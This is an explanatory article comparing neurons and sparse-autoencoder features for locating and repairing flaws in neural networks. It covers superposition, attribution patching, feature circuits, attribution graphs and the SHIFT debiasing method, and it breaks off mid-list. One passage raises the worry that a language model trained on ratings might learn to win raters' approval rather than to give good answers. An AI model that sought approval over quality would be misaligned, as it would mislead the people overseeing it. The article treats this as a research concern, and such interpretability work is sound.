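# Locating Model Flaws in Sparse-Autoencoder Features Instead of Neurons

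## Neurons, features and what it means to locate a flaw

A neural network produces its answer through a series of vectors, each a list of numbers computed from the one before. When the network misbehaves, researchers want to find the internal part responsible, examine it, and change it without retraining the whole network. They have mostly tried two kinds of part, neurons and features. A neuron is a single coordinate of one of these vectors. A feature is a direction that usually involves many coordinates. A separate small network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of these directions from recordings of the vectors.

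To test this, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a flawed classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Its task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label as well as profession did, making it a spurious cue, a signal that works on the training data but is not what the task is about. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

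The flaw has been identified but not yet located. The classifier takes its input from the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and those vectors carry information about much more than gender. Gender information helps a language model predict pronouns, so its presence in Pythia-70M is expected and is not a bug. The mistake is in how the classifier uses that information, and it was caused by the choice of biographies. Locating the flaw means finding the part that carries gender into the classifier's decision.

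### What a location gives a programmer

Software fault localization is the search for the faulty line in a program. A programmer who knows that line can read it, see what is wrong, change it and run the tests again. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2023) describes the output of fault localization as a list of places in the program, ordered by a suspiciousness score.

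The most studied scores are spectrum-based. They need only a record of which tests ran which line. A line that many failing tests run, and few passing tests run, gets a high score. One old and influential formula is Tarantula:

$$S(e)=\frac{F^+(e)/|F|}{F^+(e)/|F|+P^+(e)/|P|}$$

Here $F^+(e)$ and $P^+(e)$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run line $e$, and $|F|$ and $|P|$ are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) gives an example of a program with five tests, two of which fail. One block of code runs in both failing tests and no passing ones, so it scores 1. With the same tests, a block that runs in all five would score 0.5, and a block that runs in one failing and one passing test would score 0.6. Another common formula, Ochiai, divides $F^+(e)$ by $\sqrt{|F|\,(F^+(e)+P^+(e))}$. It gives those three blocks 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so it also ranks the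 first block highest but reverses the order of the other two.

Program-repair tools such as GenProg and Angelix use these scores to pick out statements that are likely to be faulty, according to *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026). But the scores measure correlation, so a line can score highly without causing any failures. Predicate switching, another technique that Rezaalipour and Furia tested, takes a failing test, forces one branch of the program to go the other way during the run, and marks the branch as suspicious if the test now passes. On 135 faults from 13 Python projects, the spectrum-based scores did best overall, and predicate switching did well only on the few faults that suited it. Ablation, the standard tool for neural networks, intervenes in a similar way by setting a unit to zero or to its average value and recording what changes.

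### Suspicious neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied the spectrum-based scores to neural networks. A line of code either runs or does not, but a neuron produces a number on every input, so *DeepFault* counted a neuron as active when its value was above a threshold. For each hidden neuron, it counted how many inputs fell into each of the four combinations of neuron active or inactive and network right or wrong. It then used these counts to score the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, D\*, and treated the highest-scoring neurons as suspicious.

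In their test, they took images that the network already classified correctly, altered each one slightly to raise the activations of the suspicious neurons, and measured accuracy on the altered images. They did not test a repair. On one small network for handwritten digits, raising a single neuron's activation reduced accuracy to 26% when Tarantula chose the neuron, 16% when Ochiai chose it, and 59% when it was picked at random. With ten neurons, the figures were 23%, 20% and 75%. On the networks for small colour photographs, Tarantula and Ochiai again lowered accuracy more than random choice did, but D\* did not.

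This is good evidence that the chosen neurons strongly affect the output, but much weaker evidence that they are at fault, because a neuron that works correctly would also pass the test if it strongly affected the output. The formulas also differed in where they located the suspicious neurons. On one of the photograph networks, D\* placed most of them in the early layers, and Tarantula did not.

Researchers have kept working on neurons and weights since then. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) ranks layers, then the neurons within them, by SHAP values, which divide the credit for an output among its contributors. It then repairs the weights of the top-ranked neurons. *FairFLRep* (2025) treats bias as the fault. It looks for weights in the last layer with both a large influence on the output and a large gradient of the error, then adjusts them.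 In the benchmark of *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), a fault is instead a design choice, such as the wrong activation function in two layers, which is not located in any neuron. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) tested four tools and found that grading them against a single correct repair gives inaccurate results, since a tool may propose a different repair that works equally well.

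### Neurons that respond to several things

The word "neuron" needs some care before anyone compares neurons with features. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector along for each token. People call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, this takes two steps:

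$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad y=W_{\text{out}}a+b_{\text{out}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in $a$ are the MLP activations. The vector $y$ is the MLP output, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

A coordinate of $a$ and a coordinate of $y$ are both neurons in the broad sense, but they are not equally natural units. The ReLU acts on each MLP activation separately, so each activation has its own role in the computation. The MLP output mixes these activations and goes into the residual stream. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect the axes of the residual stream to line up with anything meaningful. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. A claim that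 features are better than neurons can therefore compare features with MLP activations or with coordinates of the MLP output, and the claim about MLP activations is harder to establish.

Whichever coordinates one takes, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports an MLP activation in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older example, a neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Switching off that neuron to remove its response to cats also removes its response to cars.

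The leading explanation is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in very small networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts often occurred together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when each concept was rare, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, meaning that reading out one concept also picks up a little of its neighbours. This does little harm if concepts seldom occur together.

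Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that directions at right angles to each other also produce them if the whole set is rotated away from the axes. Bricken and colleagues use a one-neuron example to argue that a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss than a monosemantic one. In the example, four situations A, B, C and D are equally common, each is followed by its own next token, and the neuron is either on or off. If it fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. This was one reason the group stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and began decomposing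 the vectors of trained models instead.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example shows what overlap does to an attempt at repair. Take two neurons, here two coordinates of an MLP output, since those may be negative. Store three concepts in them by spacing three directions evenly around a circle:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

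The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. A concept's readout is the dot product of this vector with the concept's direction. If only concept 2 is present, at strength 1, the vector is $v_2$ and the readout of concept 2 is $v_2\cdot v_2=1$. The readouts of the other two should be 0 but are $-\tfrac12$ because of interference, which a ReLU removes here by setting negative values to 0. The scheme works because the concepts are rare. If all three were present at equal strength, the directions would add up to zero and no concept could be read back.

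Now let concept 2 be the flaw. Zeroing the second neuron turns $v_2$ into $(-\tfrac12,0)$ and lowers its readout from 1 to $\tfrac14$. But concept 3 also becomes $(-\tfrac12,0)$, and its readout also falls to $\tfrac14$, so the two concepts are indistinguishable to the rest of the network. Zeroing the first neuron is worse, because it erases concept 1 and only lowers the flaw's readout to $\tfrac34$.

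A better repair is to work out how strongly concept 2 is present, multiply $v_2$ by that strength, and subtract the result. If the strength is measured correctly, this reduces the flaw to zero and changes nothing on inputs where concept 2 is absent.

Projecting out $v_2$ avoids that dependence by removing whatever part of the vector lies along $v_2$, no matter where it came from. This takes the flaw to zero, but it also weakens concepts 1 and 3, because $v_1$ and $v_3$ both have a component along $v_2$. Concept 1 becomes $v_1+\tfrac12v_2=(\tfrac34,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4})$, so its readout drops from 1 to $\tfrac34$. Concept 3's readout drops by the same amount. The table gives each concept's readout when it alone is present at strength 1.

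| Change to the vector | Concept 1 | Concept 2 (the flaw) | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero the first neuron | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Zero the second neuron | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Subtract concept 2's own contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Project out the direction of concept 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

In a real model nobody hands the researcher the three directions, or even tells them that there are three.

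### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to learn the directions from data. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector $x$ at one chosen place for every token. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion of these vectors. Researchers then train the autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer, to rewrite each $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set called the dictionary.

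The encoder decides how active each feature is. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$ is a matrix and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, all of them learned. The decoder puts the vector back together from the feature directions $d_i$:

$$\hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

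$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, increases with every activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero. Each $d_i$ has length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

Two important settings are the sparsity level, which is how many features are active on a typical input, and the width, which is the number of features in the dictionary. In this version, $\lambda$ controls the sparsity level. Bricken and colleagues decomposed vectors of 512 MLP activations and tried widths from 512 to 131,072. Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every dimension of the vector.

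The reconstruction is never perfect. What is missing is the error term, $\varepsilon(x)=x-\hat x$, and in the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues it held between 1% and 15% of the variance of $x$. To ablate a feature without losing the error term as well, one keeps the original vector and subtracts only that feature's part of it:

$$x'=x-f_i(x)\,d_i$$

This is the subtraction from the example with three concepts, which also shows how it can go wrong. Suppose an encoder has the three correct directions and no offsets. On the input $v_1$, the dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, the ReLU leaves $(1,0,0)$, and the reconstruction is exact. On the input $v_1+v_2$, which contains two concepts, the dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. Although the directions are correct, the encoder gives each concept present half its true strength, so half of the vector ends up in the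 error term, and ablating feature 2 removes only half of what the flaw contributed.

Other methods are more powerful than the encoder at recovering how strongly each concept is active. In the theory that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map can read back every combination of active concepts only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimization, which solves a small search problem for each vector, can work with a width that grows about linearly with that number. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker method, an encoder with one matrix and one ReLU, which has about the same power as the model's own MLP layers. They worried that a powerful solver could find concepts that the model itself cannot read.

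Sparse-autoencoder variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. The ReLU version uses an L1 penalty, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

A transcoder is built almost the same way as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input $x$ of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output $y$, again as a sparse sum of learned directions. Training therefore penalises $\|y-\hat y\|_2^2$ instead of $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$. An autoencoder describes what is in a vector at one point, whereas a transcoder gives a sparse approximation of the layer's computation, so it can be used to trace which inputs to the layer led to which outputs.

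### The first comparisons with neurons

The early case for features was that people and language models found them easier to describe than neurons. Bricken and colleagues' comparison is still the most careful, because it tested features against MLP activations, the harder baseline. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP activations and a dictionary of 4,096 features, excluding 460 that never or almost never fired. One author then scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated each explanation on his confidence in it, how well it fitted the examples, how specific it was, and whether it made sense of the unit's effect on the next token.

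Researchers had previously looked only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, where many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing. The team instead sampled from the whole range of activation, from barely active to maximal. One team member scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons, and the team regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis about the unit.

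The group also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each unit and then predict the unit's behavior on new text from that explanation alone. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude judged from the explanation whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It scored 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. That gap is clear but much smaller than 12 against 0.

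One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Its direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activation follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the feature. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is an independent test of the feature, because the autoencoder learns only from activation vectors and not from how the model uses them afterwards. The team also shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. They could interpret little of it apart from features for single tokens, so the readable features in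 the original model did not come from the text alone.

All the same, it was a tiny model, and a member of the team did the scoring.

Cunningham and colleagues published at about the same time and worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. They compared 150 features with 150 directions from each of several alternatives: the coordinate axes, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature and direction, and a language model used the description to predict its activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Features scored well above the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer features had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives.

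The scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary, taken in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The "neurons" in this comparison were residual-stream coordinates, which the authors did not expect to mean much, so the result is little evidence about how features compare with MLP activations. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" in the same broad sense, and their crowdworkers also rated features as significantly more interpretable.

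*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, which answered the worry that the method might work only on toy models.

### What a location has to do

The comparison with software suggests what to ask of a location, and being easy to describe is only part of it.

A person must be able to interpret the unit. In the example of the professors and nurses, someone has to look at a unit and conclude that it represents gender and should not affect a judgement about profession. They can't conclude this if the unit responds to women's names, cooking and the letter W. The early comparisons address this requirement and little else.

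Changing the location must change the flaw and little else. A programmer checks this by running the tests that used to pass as well as the ones that failed. In the example with three concepts, zeroing the second neuron fails this check, while subtracting the flaw's own contribution passes if the activation is right. A readable unit can still fail because, as Shi and colleagues note, the network does not necessarily use a feature that is easy to describe.

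A second investigator, starting afresh, should also find the same location, just as line 40 of a program is the same line for everyone. Neurons have the advantage here because anyone who loads the model gets the same ones, even if two suspiciousness formulas rank them differently. Features exist only after someone trains a dictionary, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier findings that two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

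## How features are scored for their part in a behaviour

Even a small model has far more features than anyone can inspect. The vectors of Pythia-70M have 512 coordinates, but Marks and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features at each of 19 places in the model, over 600,000 in total. Most of these features have nothing to do with any given behaviour, so researchers need a score that picks out the few that do. Spectrum-based scores only measure correlation, so researchers usually score features by intervention. They change one feature, let the rest of the model recompute, and measure how much the output changes.

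### The indirect effect

The intervention needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Marks and colleagues use the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". The first is the clean input and the second is the patch input. The model's choice of verb can be expressed as one number, the metric:

$$m(x)=\log P(\text{are}\mid x)-\log P(\text{is}\mid x)$$

Let $a$ be the activation of some unit. The researcher runs the model on the patch input and records the unit's value, $a_{\text{patch}}$. Then the researcher runs the model on the clean input, overwrites the unit with $a_{\text{patch}}$, and lets everything after it recompute. The change in the metric is the unit's indirect effect:

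$$\mathrm{IE}=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ comes from causal inference and means that the researcher forces the value. This procedure is called activation patching. A large positive effect here means that patching the unit alone pushes the model from "is" towards "are".

The choice of inputs limits which features can score highly. A feature for schools would be about equally active on "teacher" and "teachers", so swapping its value would have an indirect effect near zero, however much the model relied on it. Some inputs, such as a biography taken from the web, have no natural partner. For these, Marks and colleagues set the unit to zero, and the score measures everything the unit contributes on that input.

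### Estimating the effect with gradients

Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every unit and every pair of inputs. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate, which multiplies the slope of the metric at the clean value by the distance the unit would move:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}=\nabla_a m\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

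One backward pass gives the slopes for every unit at once, so each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are (*AtP*, 2024). For a feature, the slope is the dot product of its direction $d_i$ with the gradient of the metric at the vector $x$. So a feature scores highly if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to its direction.

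The estimate goes wrong when the metric is not linear between the two values. Suppose $m(a)=\min(a,1)$ and patching lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The metric falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is $-1$. But the slope at $a=3$ is 0, so the estimate is $0\times(-3)=0$, even though the unit is responsible for the whole output. If patching instead raises $a$ from 0 to 3, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimate is 3, although the true effect is only 1.

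Integrated gradients is a costlier repair. It takes the slope at $N$ points between the two values and averages them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}=\left(\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_a m\Big|_{a_{\text{patch}}+\frac kN(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{patch}})}\right)(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

With $N=10$, the number Marks and colleagues used, the points in the example are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is $0.4\times(-3)=-1.2$. That is 20% too large, but far better than 0. With 100 points, the estimate would be $-1.02$. The amount of computation grows with $N$. It also grows with the depth of the network, because the method cannot treat two units in parallel if one feeds into the other.

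Real models have flat stretches like the one in the example. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, weight each token by a function that levels off, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses attention that has saturated in this way. Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with true effects for the links between model components and found only a weak relation ($R^2=0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects.

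Marks and colleagues checked their estimates on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate for features and error terms, but it underestimated their effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients reduced these errors considerably, so they used it for their circuits.

Their result does not hold for every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects ($r=0.089$) in one model that controls robots from images and instructions. Two other papers try to correct the estimate with little extra computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a term for the curvature of the metric, which helps where the metric curves smoothly but would not help in the example, since the curvature at $a=3$ is also zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact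 Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2, an older language model, produced 80% of the error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another. Measuring a few components exactly therefore removes much of the error.

### From scores to a feature circuit

Marks and colleagues turn these scores into a graph. They first rewrite each activation vector as the sum of its features, a constant offset and the error term. This leaves every value in the model unchanged, but makes each feature and error term a separate node whose effect they can estimate.

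Software that computes gradients automatically would return zero for every feature, because the error term is defined as $x-\hat x$. If a feature's activation changes $\hat x$, the error term changes by the opposite amount, so the sum of the two stays the same. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error term as a constant when they compute the gradient.

They then estimate the indirect effect of every node and keep those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. They also score each link between nodes by multiplying three numbers: the change in the upstream node, the slope of the downstream node with respect to the upstream node, and the slope of the metric with respect to the downstream node. For links from one layer's residual stream to the next, they subtract the effect that travels through the attention and MLP nodes in between, because other links already cover it. They use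 a second threshold to remove weak links.

Building one graph from many inputs requires combining the effects measured on each. If all the sentences follow a template, the third word plays the same role in each, so the method treats a feature at the third word and the same feature at the fifth as two nodes, and averages each node's effect over the examples. Words in ordinary text don't line up this way, so the method adds up a feature's effects over all the tokens of an input before averaging over inputs, and each feature appears in the graph once.

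The result is a feature circuit. To test it, they run the model with every node outside the circuit $C$ set to its average value. Let $m(C)$ be the average metric in that run, $m(M)$ the metric of the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ the metric when every node is at its average. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than averages.

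A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Take two units with $m=\min(a+b,1)$, where both are 1 on the inputs of interest and 0 on average. A circuit containing only $a$ has a faithfulness of 1, and so does a circuit containing only $b$. Completeness catches this by applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

$$\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

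This should be 0. In the example it is 1, because the unit left out can do the whole job.

### The agreement experiment

Marks and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M with four kinds of sentence, from the simple "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer noun, "managers". They used the same method to build circuits from features and from neurons, which here were coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs. They measured faithfulness on new sentences and only from layer 2 upwards, because the earliest nodes mostly respond to particular words and there was no reason to expect them to matter in new sentences.

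Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The completeness test pointed the same way. Ablating a few feature nodes was enough to destroy the model's performance, but with neurons it took hundreds. High-scoring features were also easier to read. On a scale of 0 to 100, raters gave an average of 62 to features with a large effect on agreement and 53 to random features. Neurons scored 30 and 33, so choosing neurons by their effect did not make them any more readable. (The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, not members of the public.)

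These numbers make features look somewhat better than they are because of the error terms, which hold 1% to 15% of the variance (17% in one attention layer). Each error term is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as one node, while a neuron is a single number, so a feature circuit can include a lot of unexplained information by adding one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and also plot the results without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers does moderate damage. Removing those of the residual stream as well severely disrupts the model and lowers the best performance any feature circuit can reach. The baselines also did not include MLP activations, the more natural kind of neuron.

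A circuit that a person can read may explain little of the model's behaviour. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes by hand, and its faithfulness is 0.21. It contains features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, features that detect the start of the clause, and features that promote one verb form over the other. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle the two constructions in much the same way.

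### Attribution graphs

A link between two sparse-autoencoder features is hard to score because it usually passes through an MLP layer, where the effect of one feature on the other depends on what else is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

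Replacing every MLP layer in this way gives the replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain any particular answer, so for each prompt the team adds the error terms back in and fixes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model. The outputs then match exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An attribution graph shows these effects as links between features, words, error terms and outputs. The weight of a link is the activation of the source feature times a fixed number, and the weights of all the links into a feature add up to its input. Pruning typically cuts the number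 of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

These weights are exact inside the replacement model, so the problem with slopes does not arise. But the original model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. Because attention is fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. The graph showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote Austin. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The team tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual value.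 Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged.

The team also deliberately caused a wrong answer by inhibiting the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. Because the team introduced this error, they know where it is. The model has the wrong state but still retrieves that state's capital correctly. If a model gave the same wrong answer without intervention, an attribution graph could in principle show whether it had the wrong state or had correctly identified Texas and then retrieved the wrong capital. These faults would need different repairs, and the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

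Lindsey and colleagues treat such graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since replicated and extended the method. The method does not strictly need transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found theirs worth the drawbacks, but note that the same steps also give useful results with MLP neurons.

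### Backups and interactions

In the example with $m=\min(a+b,1)$, setting either $a$ or $b$ to 0 leaves the metric at 1, so each unit has an indirect effect of zero. Setting both to 0 lowers the metric to 0. A low score therefore does not show that a unit is irrelevant, and scores for single units do not predict the effect of ablating several together.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how this happens. They subtract in the opposite order from Marks and colleagues, so a helpful unit has a positive effect. They then compare two experiments. One puts the patch value into the clean run, as above. The other puts the clean value into the patch run, which measures what the unit can do without the help of the others. The difference between the two results is the interaction:

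$$\underbrace{\text{effect in the clean run}}_{0}=\underbrace{\text{effect in the patch run}}_{1}+\underbrace{\text{interaction}}_{-1}$$

The numbers below the braces are those of unit $a$ in the example.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the units were the model's 144 attention heads, the parallel parts of its attention layers. One head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output. Its effect in the patch run was 2.575, the largest of any head, but an interaction of $-2.281$ reduced its effect in the clean run to 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers ablated the main name-copying heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit hurt performance more than ablating all 144, because without the circuit, the remaining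 heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

How much this matters depends on the inputs. How far the swap moves the unit and everything around it limits the size of the interaction, so the interaction stays small if the two inputs are nearly the same. On the agreement task of Marks and colleagues, where a single word changes between singular and plural, the two experiments ranked attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). For the sentences about names, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in a larger GPT-2. So the agreement results are fairly safe from this objection, at least if features behave as heads do, but agreement is an unusually easy case.

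Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small dictionary on GPT-2 small and found features that were strongly active when one particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for that name. But ablating the 15 most selective features together still left 98% of the answers right, so the model must have had other ways to get them. Of the ten features he examined closely, the most selective tended to have the smallest effects. When he reworded the prompts, the features were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. This is one person's experiment on an old model, with a dictionary trained only on sentences of this kind, but it shows that a score measured on one style of prompt may not hold for another.

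### Finding the place and fixing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to repair a behaviour is the place where it happens. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, such as the city of the Space Needle, they added noise to the subject so that the model could no longer answer. Then they restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time and recorded how far this recovered the right answer. Separately, they used the ROME method to overwrite the fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer, and measured how well the edit worked at each layer.

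The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit.

This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2%. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others.

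Hase and colleagues studied whole layers and short factual prompts. Newer results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit ($\rho=0.98$), but in the other the relation was weak ($\rho=0.33$). This is an easier test than the one Hase and colleagues used, which tested whether tracing could predict editing success for each fact.

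Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is located by editing the model there and showing that the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located there, unless equally thorough searches at other locations fail to find an edit that works.

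Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where a model carries some information is a different problem from finding where a change of weights would best alter its output. The two problems are closer when the repair is to ablate the feature itself, because the zero-ablation score estimates the result of that repair for one feature at a time, on the inputs used for scoring. It remains uncertain whether the estimate is accurate, whether the effects of several ablations sum, and whether they hold on new inputs.

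## Removing a spurious cue from a classifier by ablating features

Marks and colleagues used the zero-ablation score to repair their biased classifier of professors and nurses. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), deletes the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task.

Many methods for removing a spurious cue already existed, but nearly all of them needed labelled examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. Sometimes there are no such examples. If every scan of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every scan of a healthy patient from another, nobody can tell from the data whether a classifier has learned to recognise the disease or the hospital. Marks and colleagues mention a similar worry about language models trained on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters approve of exactly the good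 answers during training, a model gets the same ratings whether it learns to be good or to win approval. With SHIFT, a person supplies the missing information by interpreting what each feature represents.

### The four steps

SHIFT starts from a trained classifier, its training data, and dictionaries for the model underneath.

1. Compute the feature circuit behind the classifier's answers. The metric is $-\log C(y\mid x)$, where $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$. The score for each feature is the estimated effect of setting it to zero.
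2. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
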